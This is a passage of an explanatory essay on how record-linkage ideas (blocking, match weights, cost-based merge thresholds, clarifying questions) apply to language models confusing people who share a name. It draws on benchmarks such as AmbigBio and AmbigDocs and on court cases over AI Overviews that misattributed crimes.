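Blocking can miss true matches. As Sadinle notes, the program assumes that records in different blocks do not match, so a single wrong digit in a postal code can split one person into two. *A Comparison of Blocking Methods for Record Linkage* (2014) reports that in one test file, requiring both the first and the last name to agree eliminated 99.98% of the pairs but kept only 39.2% of the true matches.

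These losses are easy to overlook because, as Murray explains, the error rates that a program estimates after blocking apply only to the pairs it compared. If blocking keeps 95% of the true matches and the program identifies 98% of those, it will report that it missed 2%, when it actually missed about 7% of all true matches.

### Several keys in turn

To lose fewer matches to errors in any one key, programs usually block several times with different keys and keep every pair that shares at least one of them. In an example from Murray, one file lists a Jane Calder and the other a Jane Kalder with the same postal code. Both files also list a Heather Porter, with postal code 51236 in one and 15236 in the other. Blocking on the first letter of the surname keeps the two Heathers together but separates the two Janes, and blocking on the postal code does the reverse. Using both keys in turn keeps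 both likely matches and eliminates the other four of the six possible pairs.

The same approach works for the two large files. Suppose that 100,000 people appear in both, that each of two keys has 1,000 equally common values, and that each agrees for 95% of true matches. If errors in the two keys are independent, the results are:

| Pairs the program compares | Number of comparisons | True matches kept |
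|---|---|---|
| All | 10¹² | 100% |
| Those that share one particular key | 10⁹ | 95% |
| Those that share either key | about 2 × 10⁹ | 99.75% |
| Those that share both keys | about 10⁶ | 90.25% |

A second pass doubles the work but reduces the missed matches from 5,000 to 250. *VIEW* (2021) reports a real case in which researchers linked two lists of organizations, first comparing only entries with the same postal code. This left 85 entries in one list and 171 in the other unmatched. In a second pass, they ignored the postal code and looked for identical names or addresses. Of the 39 pairs that agreed on only name or only address, 37 were true matches with a wrong postal code in one of the lists.

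Some files have no good key. In *Scaling Bayesian Probabilistic Record Linkage with Post-Hoc Blocking*, McVeigh, Spahn and Murray (2020) linked Californian voter lists from 1932 and 1936, with more than 260,000 records each. The lists contained little besides names, addresses and occupations, and software had misread parts of the scanned pages. Any strict key would have missed the matches for many voters, so they first used the evidence from all the fields to find groups of records with doubtful matches, and then concentrated the slow calculations on those groups.

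The six documents about the two Anna Bergs pose the same difficulty. Blocking on birth year would keep only one of the six true matches, and blocking on city would keep two. Even using both keys in turn would leave the news item about the patent trial unmatched, because it gives neither a birth year nor a city. Blocking on the name would keep all six true matches, but also all nine pairs that join the chemist to the lawyer.

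A shared block is therefore only a reason to compare two records, and match weights and thresholds then determine whether to merge them. In the large files, the first key leaves 10⁹ pairs, of which 95,000 are true matches, or about one in 10,500. A program that merged every pair within a block would be wrong almost every time.

### Searching for a name

When a user asks a chatbot about Anna Berg and the system searches for her name, the results are much like a block. Record linkage would next compare the documents' birth years, cities and occupations. A retrieval system instead places the documents in the prompt. The model has to make any comparison itself as it reads, and that comparison produces no match weight or decision that anyone could check.

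*Co-LMLM* (2026) describes a language model that looks up facts mid-sentence. When the researchers asked who wrote the book *Rage*, the lookup returned Bob Woodward, and the model gave that name. The expected answer was Jonathan Kellerman, who wrote a different book with the same title. The question gave only the title, so the system had no other detail to compare. Practitioners interviewed for *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Industry* (2025) reported a similar problem with company data, where it can be hard to tell whether two entries concern the same thing or merely have similar names.

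A true block contains every record with the key, whereas a retriever ranks the documents and passes only the first few to the model. If 40 documents concern the chemist and 3 concern the lawyer, and the retriever passes on five, all five may be about the chemist. The model then can't merge the two women, since it receives documents about only one of them, but a user who meant the lawyer will get facts about the chemist.

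Articles usually name a person once and then use other expressions, so the passage that answers a question often lacks the name in the question. *BITEM at the NTCIR-19 R2C2 Task* (2026) describes a retrieval system that divides articles into about 2.1 million passages of roughly 200 words. To handle missing names, the system stores the article's title and section heading with each passage, and it has a second index for questions that describe someone without naming them. It also labels passages with people's names, but it assigns a label wherever the name appears, so two people with the same name get the same label.

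Many retrievers turn the question and each passage into vectors and choose the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's, rather than looking for exact words. Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *With Argus Eyes*, found that such retrievers consistently miss some relevant subjects. They used Wikipedia paragraphs about related subjects as queries and checked whether the target subject appeared among the first 50 of 800 candidates. With Contriever, a common retriever, it did about 11% of the time, compared with 6% for a random ranking. This shows that a retriever can have the equivalent of low pair completeness, but not how often a search for a name fails, because these queries were much harder. The researchers could also partly predict from a subject's vector whether the retriever would miss it.

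### Biographies from five passages

Chiang and Lee tested what models do when a search returns passages about several people with the same name. Their dataset, AmbigBio, contains 500 names from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list articles with the same title. Each name belongs to 4.6 people on average. For each name, a retriever selected five 100-word passages from Wikipedia, and a model had to write a biography using only those passages. The passages kept their titles, such as "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)", so the prompt often showed which person a passage was about.

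The biography of Dick Hanley described earlier came from this experiment. It gives 1970 as the year the swimmer died, though he lived until 2022. The biography has a perfect FActScore but scores only 67% on D-FActScore, Chiang and Lee's own measure.

If A is the list of single claims in a text and Wikipedia is the reference source, then

FActScore = claims that any page supports / |A|

D-FActScore first divides the claims into groups A₁, A₂ and so on, so that each group contains the claims a reader would take to be about one individual. It then assigns each group to the real person who fits it best and checks the claims against that person's page alone:

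D-FActScore = Σᵢ claims in Aᵢ that the assigned person's page supports / |A|

Suppose a model writes that Anna Berg is a chemist, works in Uppsala, won a research prize and was born in 1984. All four claims are true of some Anna Berg, so FActScore is 100%. A reader would take them to be about one woman, and the best fit is the chemist, for whom three of the four are true, so D-FActScore is 75%. If the text had attributed the birth year to "another Anna Berg, a lawyer", the claims would form two groups and both scores would be 100%.

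D-FActScore detects when a model merges different people, but not when it picks someone other than the person the user meant, because an accurate biography of the wrong namesake also scores 100%.

The human annotators who scored ChatGPT and Llama also scored Tulu, another open model. For each biography, they counted how many separate people a reader would recognize and how many real people its facts came from.

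| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would recognize | People the facts came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (early 2023) | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |

The last two columns explain much of the difference. ChatGPT usually wrote a separate biography for each namesake in the passages, whereas Llama wrote one biography with facts from 1.7 people on average. Llama scores higher than Tulu on FActScore but lower on D-FActScore. Chiang and Lee attribute this to Llama's tendency to copy sentences from the passages, which keeps each claim accurate but doesn't separate the people.

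The prompt probably encouraged merging, because its instructions were to write a biography of "the person" and its two worked examples each described a single individual. ChatGPT tended to describe several people even though neither example did. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 86.4%, hardly better than the smaller model's 86.0%. Both scores come from an automatic version of the measure, which gives higher scores than human annotators do. When both were applied to the same biographies by the smaller model, the automatic score was 86.4% and the human score was 78.4%.

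Popularity had little influence on which namesake a model chose. When the passages covered several people and the biography described only one, that person had the most Wikipedia page views in 45–55% of cases. A random choice between two candidates would give 50%. Popularity has a much clearer effect on what models recall from their weights.

### Questions with several right answers

The two other main tests of this kind use short questions. In AmbigDocs, Lee and colleagues wrote 36,098 questions about names shared by people, places or other things, and supplied a document for each possible answer. One question asks when Senator Grundy served in the United States Senate. Felix Grundy served from 1829 to 1838 and Joseph Grundy from 1929 to 1930. Llama-2-7b merged them, answering that Senator Grundy served from 1929 to 1930 "and again" from 1829 to 1838, even though the dates are too far apart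 for one person.

GPT-4 gave every answer, each with the right name, in 39% of cases and a merged answer in 21%. Two worked examples in the prompt raised the share of complete answers to 59% and reduced the share of merged ones to 13%. The facts were easy to find in a single document. When GPT-4 received only one, its reply contained on average 86% of the words in the reference answer, compared with 63% when it received all the documents.

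*Who's Who* (Pham, Ngo and colleagues, 2024) found a similar gap with WhoQA, a set of 5,152 questions such as "What is George Washington's occupation?" The passages for that question describe the president, an inventor and a jazz trombonist. A reply counts as correct only if it includes all the answers.

| Model | One passage at a time | All passages together | All passages, with a warning and examples |
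|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 97.8% | 83.8% | 86.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 97.9% | 36.0% | 58.9% |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 95.9% | 28.2% | 66.8% |

A model can score low here without merging people. Qwen often gave just one of the answers, and GPT-3.5 often pointed out that several people had the name and asked which one the user meant, both of which count as failures. A reply could also call the president a trombonist and still count as correct if it mentioned every occupation. AmbigDocs measures merging more directly because it checks whether each answer appears with the right name.

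These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, repeated AmbigDocs with somewhat newer models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B. In their procedure, separate copies of a model each read one document and proposed an answer. Another copy then compared the answers and decided whether they conflicted or concerned different people. The first copies could revise their answers over several rounds. GPT-4o-mini scored 11.5 percentage points higher with this procedure than with all the documents in one prompt.

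Reading the documents separately also helps keep a person with few documents from being left out of the answer when a namesake has many. On a harder set of 500 questions that also included false and irrelevant documents, the ordinary methods did worse as the number of documents per answer became more uneven. The best of them got 32.6% of the questions completely right.

### Asking for the comparison

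The separate readers help partly because the procedure includes an explicit comparison. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *When Names Cross Scripts*, tested the comparison alone. They gave five systems pairs of names from sources about the Mongol Empire and asked whether both names in each pair referred to the same person. The systems could decline to decide. In five pairs, the names were identical but belonged to different people, such as two women called Oghul Qaimish.

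From the names alone, the systems got none of the 25 decisions right. When each name came with a description based on its own source, they got 24 right and abstained once. Five pairs are too few to estimate an error rate reliably, but chance can't explain an improvement this large.

A shared or similar name can also outweigh good evidence. One of the systems, Qwen3-8B, correctly separated ten pairs of people when given only their descriptions. When Chen and Zhang added the names, it merged all ten. In record linkage terms, it gave the name too much weight compared with the details that differed.

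*OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026) studies the same kind of question for records of people and companies in a sanctions database. With an automatically optimized prompt, a model with 14 billion parameters reached an F1 score of 98.23%, where F1 combines the share of its matches that are right with the share of true matches it finds. The prompt included an instruction to treat two records as the same entity if the model found no conflict between them. This rule can work when most pairs without a conflict are true matches. It would be dangerous for the Anna Bergs, because the news item about the trial conflicts with neither woman's profile and would match both.

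All these tests measure how well a model reads documents in its prompt, where it can in principle compare every detail before answering. A model that keeps two namesakes apart in these tests may still merge them when it answers from parametric memory and has no documents to compare.

### Counting a person's documents

A search of the training data for "Anna Berg" counts both women's documents and omits documents that use another form of the name. *MediaGraph* (2026), a study of Indian news, gives examples of both problems. "Lalu Prasad" and "Lalu Prasad Yadav" are the same politician, while "Bhupinder Singh" and "Bhupendra Singh" are two different men. A program that ignores small differences in spelling would merge the two Singhs, and one that requires identical names would treat the politician as two people.

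Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, built a training collection in which researchers can count mentions of a person instead of strings. It consists of English Wikipedia, divided into 10.5 million passages, and 12 models trained on it with up to a billion parameters. The researchers connected some 400 million mentions to Wikidata identifiers, using three sources:

- Hyperlinks connect a mention to an article that a human editor chose.
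- Entity linking, which assigns a mention to an identified person or thing, covers names without a hyperlink. The software compares the text around the name with short descriptions of the candidates and gives each a score.
- Coreference resolution connects pronouns and phrases such as "the team" to the names they stand for.

In an article about the American football player Josh Allen, "Buffalo" sometimes means his team, the Buffalo Bills, and sometimes the city. The system linked one mention of "Buffalo" to the team because it belonged with other mentions of the team in the article, and linked another to the city with a score of 0.98. For the main comparison, the researchers accepted entity links and coreference links with scores of at least 0.6. The procedure resembles record linkage in that it finds candidates by name, compares them by description and uses 0.6 as the threshold.

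They then compared this index with ordinary text search for 1,000 people, places and other subjects. For each subject, another model judged up to 100 sampled passages from each method. The index found more correct passages than text search for 66.3–80.4% of the subjects, depending on the type of search. As the methods returned more passages per subject, over 97% of those from the index remained correct. The share of correct passages fell to 84% for a search that used only the standard name and to 27% for one that also used aliases and ignored capitalization.

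Searching for aliases finds documents that the standard name misses, but it also brings in more false candidates, as each additional key does in blocking. In record linkage, the comparison step would remove them, but a text search counts them all. For example, a query that includes "The Queen City" to find more passages about Buffalo also returns passages about other cities with that nickname.

The index can count only people with a Wikidata identifier, and the software may assign an unknown Anna Berg's mentions to a namesake who has one. Building it also takes a lot of computation. Eight powerful processors needed five days to annotate 3.6 billion tokens, which is about 0.09% of the number used to train the OLMo 2 models. Annotating that much text would take the same hardware about 15 years.

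With better counts, the researchers also found that the number of passages mentioning both a question's subject and its answer predicted a model's accuracy better than Wikipedia page views did. Among facts that appeared in more than 1,000 passages, those the model had learned were more likely to appear with both names in full, instead of a pronoun or a description. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a model may learn less about a person from mentions that don't name them.

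### A shared name in training

The article about Josh Allen is too long for one passage, and in the second passage he is only "Allen". The annotation software used the whole article to determine which Allen this was. The model trained on each passage separately, so it processed the second without access to the full name in the first.

The documents about the two Anna Bergs are even further apart, since a model may process one thousands of training steps after the other. The shared name still connects them because the same tokens pass through the same weights, and what the model learns from the chemist's staff page can change its predictions about the lawyer. But training has no step that compares the documents, so if the model learns to distinguish the women, it is only because the surrounding words help it predict the text.

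Blocking also prevents records in different blocks from ever matching, but language model training has no such barrier. One model named Kim Jong Un as a famous North Korean singer, confusing two people with no name in common. The lack of a barrier can also help. If a chemist changed her surname, a single article that mentions both surnames may be enough for a model to connect them.

If a chatbot runs a search and then gives the chemist's birth year for the lawyer, the search results show where the error arose. If they contained only the chemist's page, the error came from the search. If they contained both women's pages, the model failed to keep the two apart. For an answer from memory, an index like Gottesman and colleagues' could list every training passage about each woman, but it couldn't show which passages led to the wrong year.

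## What a false merge costs, and who pays

If a chatbot gives the lawyer Anna Berg the chemist's birth year, the mistake probably harms nobody. If the chemist had been convicted of fraud and the chatbot attributed the conviction to the lawyer, the lawyer could lose clients. The evidence that the two women are one person would be equally weak in both cases, but a careful writer would want much more evidence before repeating the conviction than the birth year. Decision theory gives a formula for how much more.

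### The threshold for merging

Let p be the probability that two records concern the same person, C the cost of a false merge and D the cost of a missed match. Merging costs C if the records concern two people, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C. Keeping the records apart costs D if they concern one person, so its expected cost is p × D. Merging is the cheaper choice when (1 − p) × C < p × D, which rearranges to

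p > C/(C + D)

The threshold for merging depends only on the ratio of the harm from a false merge to the harm from a missed match. If the two are equally harmful, a program should merge whenever a match is more likely than not. If a false merge is twenty times as harmful, the program should merge only when the probability of a match is above 20/21, or about 95.2%.

The table applies the rule to three match probabilities from the earlier Anna Berg example: 96% (all four details agree), 58% (city not yet compared) and 31% (no birth year in one document).

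| Cost of a false merge to cost of a missed match | Threshold | Pair at 96% | Pair at 58% | Pair at 31% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 20 | 4.8% | merge | merge | merge |
| 1 to 1 | 50% | merge | merge | keep apart |
| 20 to 1 | 95.2% | merge | keep apart | keep apart |
| 99 to 1 | 99% | keep apart | keep apart | keep apart |

If a false merge is 20 times as bad as a missed match, the first pair only just qualifies for merging, with an unrounded match probability of 95.6%. If a missed match counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss is 0.88 from merging the pair and 0.96 from keeping it apart. Allowing for the link between city and occupation lowered the probability to 88%, at which the program should keep the records apart.

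In bits, the rule is to merge when the prior and the match weights add up to more than log₂(C/D). This threshold is 4.3 bits when C/D is 20 and 6.6 bits when it is 99. Each time a false merge becomes twice as harmful relative to a missed one, the program needs one more bit of evidence. Fellegi and Sunter's rule doesn't use C or D. The user chooses two acceptable error rates instead, but that choice is still a judgment about which error is worse.

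C also depends on which fact is misattributed. Crediting the wrong Anna Berg with a research prize is embarrassing, but attributing someone else's criminal conviction to her may ruin her. A program that merges whole records has to set its threshold for the most harmful fact in them. A chatbot could in principle use a different threshold for each fact, and mention the prize while leaving out the conviction.

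### One wrong link among many documents

Linkage programs often chain their links. If one document matches a second and the second matches a third, all three go into the same file. A single wrong link can therefore join all the documents on both sides of it. Suppose a program has correctly grouped 40 documents about the chemist and 3 about the lawyer. One wrong link between the groups creates 40 × 3 = 120 false pairs.

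The lawyer, who is less well known, bears nearly all of the harm. Of the 43 documents in the merged file, 40 are about the chemist and 3 are about the lawyer. For someone who wants to learn about the lawyer, 93% of the file is about the wrong woman, compared with 7% for someone who wants to learn about the chemist.

The lawyer no longer has a usable file, but a count of pairs would not show this. The 43 documents make 903 pairs, and an evaluator would find that 783 of them (87%) were correct and that the program had missed no correct pairs.

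More documents also mean more opportunities for a wrong link. If the program has a one in 1,000 chance of wrongly accepting each of the 120 mixed pairs, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong link is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰, or 11%. At one in 100, it is 70%. If the chemist had 4,000 documents instead of 40, an error rate of only one in 10,000 would also give a 70% chance. The more documents a famous namesake has, the lower the program's error rate must be to protect the other person.

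Real errors are not independent, because documents with few details, like the news item about the patent trial, are the most likely to connect the wrong groups. A program could add a new document to a file only if it matches most of the documents already there. That would protect the lawyer, but it would probably leave the news item out of every file.

Merging 3 documents about one woman with 40 about another creates 120 false pairs, and keeping the two groups apart when they are about the same woman loses 120 true pairs. Counted in pairs, both errors grow equally with the size of the groups, so the threshold for merging stays the same. It rises only if we count the effect on people. A missed match leaves 3 documents out of a file that should hold 43, while a false merge gives one woman a file in which 40 of the 43 documents are about somebody else.

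Since a language model draws no explicit links, this arithmetic applies directly only to databases, including those that people build from a model's statements.

### Two name-matching rules and their costs

In 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car on credit at a Nissan dealership in Dublin, California. The dealer refused after seeing his credit report, in which the agency TransUnion had flagged him as a "potential match" to a name on a US Treasury list. American companies may not do business with the people on that list, who include suspected terrorists. TransUnion's product compared only first and last names, according to Midpage's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*. Ramirez's name was similar but not identical to a listed person's, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court rules no right to sue for some wrongly labeled* (2021). His wife bought the car in her own name. The incident embarrassed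 Ramirez in front of his family, and he canceled a vacation because of the alert, according to Class Defense Blog's *Supreme Court Adopts Robust View of Article III Standing Limitations in TransUnion* (2021).

Such an alert can be weak evidence of a match. In an invented example where one customer in a million is on the list and one in a thousand shares a listed name, the probability of a match is about 0.1%, as it was for the name Anna Berg alone. By the cost rule, refusing everyone who triggers an alert makes sense only if serving a listed person does about 1,000 times as much harm as turning away an innocent one.

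A dealer might accept that ratio, because breaking sanctions law can bring heavy penalties and a lost sale costs comparatively little. But that calculation leaves out the harm to Ramirez. Comparing birth dates would have been an easy improvement wherever the list gave them. With the values of m and u used earlier, different birth dates make a match about twenty times less likely.

Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with such alerts in their files. He claimed, among other things, that TransUnion had not followed the reasonable procedures to ensure accuracy that the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires. The jury awarded each person nearly $1,000 for violations of the act and over $6,000 in punitive damages, according to the Federalist Society, a legal organization. An appeals court reduced the total from about $60 million to $40 million.

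In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court overturned the award, holding that only the 1,853 people whose reports TransUnion had provided to other businesses had suffered a concrete harm from the inaccurate alerts. The other 6,332 had the same kind of alert in their files but could not sue over it in federal court. At about $4,900 each, the average under the reduced award, the 1,853 claims would total about $9 million. A company that expects to pay only for the false matches it passes on has less reason to prevent the rest.

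Such a company may set its threshold too low. If a false merge costs twenty times as much as a missed match but the company bears only a tenth of the cost of a false merge, it acts as though the ratio were 2 to 1 and sets its threshold at 67% instead of 95%. It would then merge the Anna Berg pair at 88%. The same can happen with a chatbot, because the user notices a missing fact but is usually not the person wrongly described. Damages can raise the threshold by making the company pay more of the cost.

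The harm from acting on a match has been measured in elections. *One Person, One Vote* (Goel, Meredith and colleagues, 2020) studied attempts to detect double voting in the United States by looking for registrations with the same name and birth date. Many such pairs are coincidences. For example, 10,000 voters who share a name form about 50 million pairs. With the earlier u-probability of 0.0001 for a birth date, about 5,000 of those pairs also share a birth date.

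One study estimated that about one in 4,000 voters cast two ballots in the 2012 presidential election. The true rate may be lower, because officials sometimes mark the wrong person as having voted. A clerical error rate of 1.3% would be enough to explain all the apparent double votes.

For some states, Goel and colleagues also had data from Social Security numbers, which make it easier to tell whether two registrations belong to one person. They used these data to assess a proposal to cancel the older of two registrations that share a name and birth date, and found that it could impede about 300 legitimate votes for each double vote it prevented. The proposal therefore makes sense only if stopping one double vote matters more than protecting about 300 legitimate ones, even though an extra vote and a lost vote each change the count by one.

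Some of the 300 votes would be lost even though the match was correct. Someone who has moved may have two registrations but vote only once, using the older one, and canceling it could block that person's legitimate vote. The figure therefore measures the harm done by the whole policy, not just by false matches. Even a correct match doesn't by itself justify canceling a registration.

### Search summaries in court

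Several recent lawsuits concern false merges in Google's AI-written search answers. These answers use retrieval, so the cases are not evidence about merges in parametric memory.

In December 2025 Ashley MacIsaac, a Cape Breton fiddler, said that the Sipekne'katik First Nation, near Halifax, had canceled one of his concerts after confronting him with an AI Overview, a summary that Google displays above its search results. The First Nation later apologized publicly, according to Narcity's *Ashley MacIsaac files civil lawsuit against Google*. MacIsaac's statement of claim alleged that the overview falsely described him as having several convictions, including for sexual assault and luring a child online, and as being on the national sex offender registry. The offender was a Newfoundland man with the same surname, according to Unpublished's *Ashley MacIsaac sues Google for $1.5M over AI Overview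 sex-crime mixup*.

If about 4,000 Canadians had this surname (an invented figure), merging on the surname alone would make sense only if missing a true match were about 4,000 times as harmful as calling an innocent man a sex offender.

CKOM, a Canadian radio station, reported that MacIsaac sought $1.5 million and argued that Google should not be less liable just because software had published the words. He ended the suit with a notice filed on 29 July 2026, according to 105.9 The Region (2026), and none of his allegations were proven in court. By the time of Unpublished's report, overviews about MacIsaac mentioned the earlier errors, and a search for the other man's crimes returned a warning about the mistaken link, which still placed MacIsaac's name next to those crimes.

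A German publishing house obtained a ruling over a Google AI Overview. When someone searched for the publisher's name together with "Betrugsmasche" (scam), a term that Google's autocomplete suggested, the overview said the company was known for dubious practices, lured customers into unwanted subscriptions and often changed its name. The publisher and a subsidiary said that this information concerned other firms, with which they had no connection.

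On 28 May 2026 a Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), granted them a preliminary injunction against most of the statements. Later versions of the overview included a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious firm "mentioned in a similar context". Shared context may therefore have contributed to the error, as it did when Copilot described the court reporter Martin Bernklau as the perpetrator of crimes he had covered.

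German law distinguishes direct interferers, who cause an infringement themselves, from indirect ones, who contribute to it. Courts have long treated search engines as indirect interferers, which become liable only after someone notifies them of an obvious infringement (Oxford Law Blogs, 2026). The Munich court held Google liable as a direct interferer because it regarded the overview as Google's own statement. The overview had its own wording and structure, opened with the answer "yes", and included advice on what users should do.

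Above all, it contained claims that were in none of the linked pages. The first source it cited, a law firm's warning about another company, did not mention the publisher. The court noted that the publisher could not have sued the people who wrote those pages, since none of them had made the claim. If Google were not liable either, the publisher might have had no remedy. Fact-checking has a similar gap, since the merged biography of Dick Hanley got a perfect score even though the combination of its facts was false.

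Google argued that users could open the links and check the summary. The court replied that the overview was understandable on its own, gave users no reason to check it, and would be much less useful if they had to read every source. Google could compare its summary with the underlying pages without contacting their authors. The court was in effect asking Google for the comparison that a linkage program makes before it merges two records.

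The publisher had to do much of the work of correcting the error. Its lawyers emailed a complaint to Google on 2 February 2026. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form. On 10 February the publisher still received a similar overview, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. According to the law firm SKW Schwarz's newsletter *KI Flash* (2026), the court did not consider switching off one particular answer sufficient, because the AI could generate similar text again. The injunction allows fines of up to €250,000 per violation, but the case was not about damages. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reported that the case was on appeal in June 2026.

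Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court (LG Berlin II, 2026) reached a different conclusion in a trademark case. A perfume company had objected to AI Overviews that mentioned its brands alongside cheaper imitations. The court found that Google had not itself used the trademarks. It reasoned that users would see the texts as a search format, and that each statement linked to a search result that supported it. SKW Schwarz considers the two decisions compatible, because the Munich overview went well beyond its sources and the Berlin texts did not. On that reasoning, a false merge is more likely to count as the company's own statement, unless the same mistake was already in one of the sources.

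*Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes another German case, before the regional court in Aachen. A doctor had been a professor and chief physician at a university hospital until June 2026. In August, a colleague told him what Google's AI Mode, which writes longer answers to searches, returned for his name and the word "Freistellung" (release from duties). The answer attributed to him a suspension, a criminal conviction and several labor court cases that all concerned another former professor.

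The doctor explained the error to Google the same day, but Google declined to act. A lawyer's warning letter in September also had no effect, and a search with additional terms produced similar texts. The court then prohibited the false answers in a preliminary injunction.

Pfitzer reports that the Aachen court held Google responsible as a "Störer" (interferer). The term covers both direct and indirect interferers, so it does not show whether the court, like the Munich court, regarded the answer as Google's own statement. The distinction may have mattered less here because Google had known of the complaint for weeks, and even an indirect interferer can be liable after a warning.

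According to DLA Piper, a 2025 California law, AB 316, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and whether the harm was foreseeable.

None of this settles how a court would treat a merge from parametric memory. The Munich court relied partly on Google's ability to compare the overview with its sources, and an answer from a model's weights has no such sources. But the company also couldn't point to a list of links and say it was only summarizing other people's pages. A court might therefore find it easier to treat the answer as the company's own statement, even though the error would be harder for the company to prevent.

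### When a missed match costs more

A strict merging rule protects namesakes, but it also produces more splits, which can do serious harm. Suppose a hospital has two records for one patient, and only one mentions a penicillin allergy. A doctor who opens the other record may prescribe penicillin, which could kill the patient. If a missed match is twenty times as harmful as a false merge, the threshold for merging is a 4.8% probability of a match, so even a pair at 31% should count as a match.

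However, merging the records would transfer everything in them. A different patient's blood group or a note saying "no known allergies" could be as dangerous as a missing warning, so a separate threshold for each use of a fact is better. A false allergy warning usually leads the doctor to check again or choose another antibiotic, so C is low and D is high. For a reassuring fact, C is high and D is low, because wrongly concluding that a patient has no allergy is far worse than having to ask.

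Research on groups of people also calls for a relatively high D. In the radiation research that Newcombe and colleagues had in mind, missing some cancer deaths would make radiation look safer than it was. A false link would also distort the totals, but it would not accuse or endanger anyone by name. Researchers may therefore accept more false links than a credit agency should, if they estimate and correct for both kinds of error.

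The choice is harder when both errors are serious. Suppose a surgeon loses the right to practice in one country and then works in another under a married name. If a chatbot treats the two names as two people, patients miss a warning that could protect them. If it merges the surgeon with an innocent colleague, it may end the colleague's career. If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold for merging is 50%, the same as when both are equally trivial.

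The difference is in how much a wrong decision costs. At the threshold, both choices have the same expected cost:

C × D/(C + D)

If C and D are both 1, this is 0.5. If they are both 1,000, it is 500, and neither merging the records nor keeping them apart can reduce it, but more evidence can. A medical license number may settle whether the two surgeons are one person, and at these stakes it is worth looking up before answering.

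## Abstention: when to ask which person is meant

When the evidence about a person is too weak, a chatbot can often get more by asking the user whom they mean. In record linkage, a clerk similarly looks for more evidence on pairs that a program has set aside as possible links. Asking takes the user's time, and reviewing pairs takes the clerk's. Fellegi and Sunter worked out a rule that leaves the clerk as little as possible to do. With a penalty for the time each question takes, their rule can also help decide when a chatbot should ask.

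### The three-way rule

When two documents share the name Anna Berg and each give a birth year, an occupation and a city, those three fields can agree or disagree in eight patterns. The table ranks the patterns by match weight, leaving out the weight of the name, and uses the m and u values from the earlier example.

| Fields that agree | Chance if one person (m) | Chance if two people (u) | Weight (bits) | Decision |
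|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 68.4% | 0.003% | +14.5 | link |
| Birth year and occupation | 17.1% | 0.057% | +8.2 | link |
| Birth year and city | 7.6% | 0.097% | +6.3 | link |
| Occupation and city | 3.6% | 0.147% | +4.6 | possible link |
| Birth year | 1.9% | 1.843% | 0.0 | possible link |
| Occupation | 0.9% | 2.793% | −1.6 | non-link |
| City | 0.4% | 4.753% | −3.6 | non-link |
| None | 0.1% | 90.307% | −9.8 | non-link |

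Whoever runs the program first chooses two error rates. Suppose the program may link at most 0.2% of the pairs that concern different women (μ) and separate at most 2% of the pairs that concern the same woman (λ). It adds up the u column from the top and links the first three patterns, which total 0.157%, because the fourth would exceed the limit. It then adds up the m column from the bottom and separates the last three patterns, which total 1.4%, because the next would exceed the limit. The two patterns in between are possible links, so 5.5% of the true matches and about 2% of the other pairs go to the clerk. Murray mentions that the full rule also decides a random share of the pairs at each boundary, to use up the error rates exactly.

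Fellegi and Sunter proved that no other rule with the same two error rates sends fewer pairs to review. Linking all pairs with a given pattern adds the pattern's u to the false-match rate and removes a share of the true matches, equal to its m, from the clerk's review. To remove as many as possible within the limit on false matches, the program links the patterns with the highest m/u first, which is the order of their match weights. The same reasoning applies to ruling out matches, starting from the bottom of the table.

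A stricter limit on false links gives the clerk much more work. If the program may link only 0.05% of the pairs about different women, it can link a pair only when all three fields agree, and the share of true matches that go to review rises from 5.5% to 30%.

The theorem applies to each pair separately, which is a weakness when several candidates could match one record, as both the chemist and the lawyer could match the news item. Sadinle therefore lets a program leave such a record unresolved instead of picking a candidate arbitrarily. The same problem arises when a user asks about "Anna Berg".

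### The price of a question

In 1968 Benjamin Tepping gave each of the three actions a cost and chose the one with the lowest expected cost, as Binette and Steorts describe. Let a false merge cost C, a missed match D and a question Q, and let p again be the probability of a match. The expected costs are

- merge: (1 − p) × C
- keep apart: p × D
- ask: Q

Let p be the probability that two mentions refer to the same person, and let C, D and Q be the losses from a wrong merge, a wrong separation and asking a question. Merging has a lower expected loss than asking when p > 1 − Q/C, and keeping the mentions apart has a lower expected loss than asking when p < Q/D. With C = 20, D = 1 and Q = 0.5, a program should merge when p is above 97.5%, keep the mentions apart when p is below 50%, and ask in between.

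| Match probability | Cost of merging | Cost of keeping apart | Cost of asking | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.50 | ask |
| 58% | 8.5 | 0.58 | 0.50 | ask |
| 31% | 13.7 | 0.31 | 0.50 | keep apart |

Without the option of asking, the pair at 96% just qualified for a merge and the pair at 58% did not. With that option, both pairs call for a question. Asking is no longer better than deciding at any probability once Q reaches C × D/(C + D), the expected loss at the two-way threshold. Here that loss is 0.95. For the two surgeons it was 500, so almost any question about them would be worth asking.

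This calculation assumes that the user's answer always settles which person is meant. But a user who has only seen a name in an old letter may not know what Anna Berg did for a living. The value of asking is proportional to how often the answer settles the matter. For the pair at 58%, asking is worthwhile only if it succeeds at least 87% of the time. For the pair at 96%, 57% is enough, because the best alternative to asking is worse than it is for the first pair.

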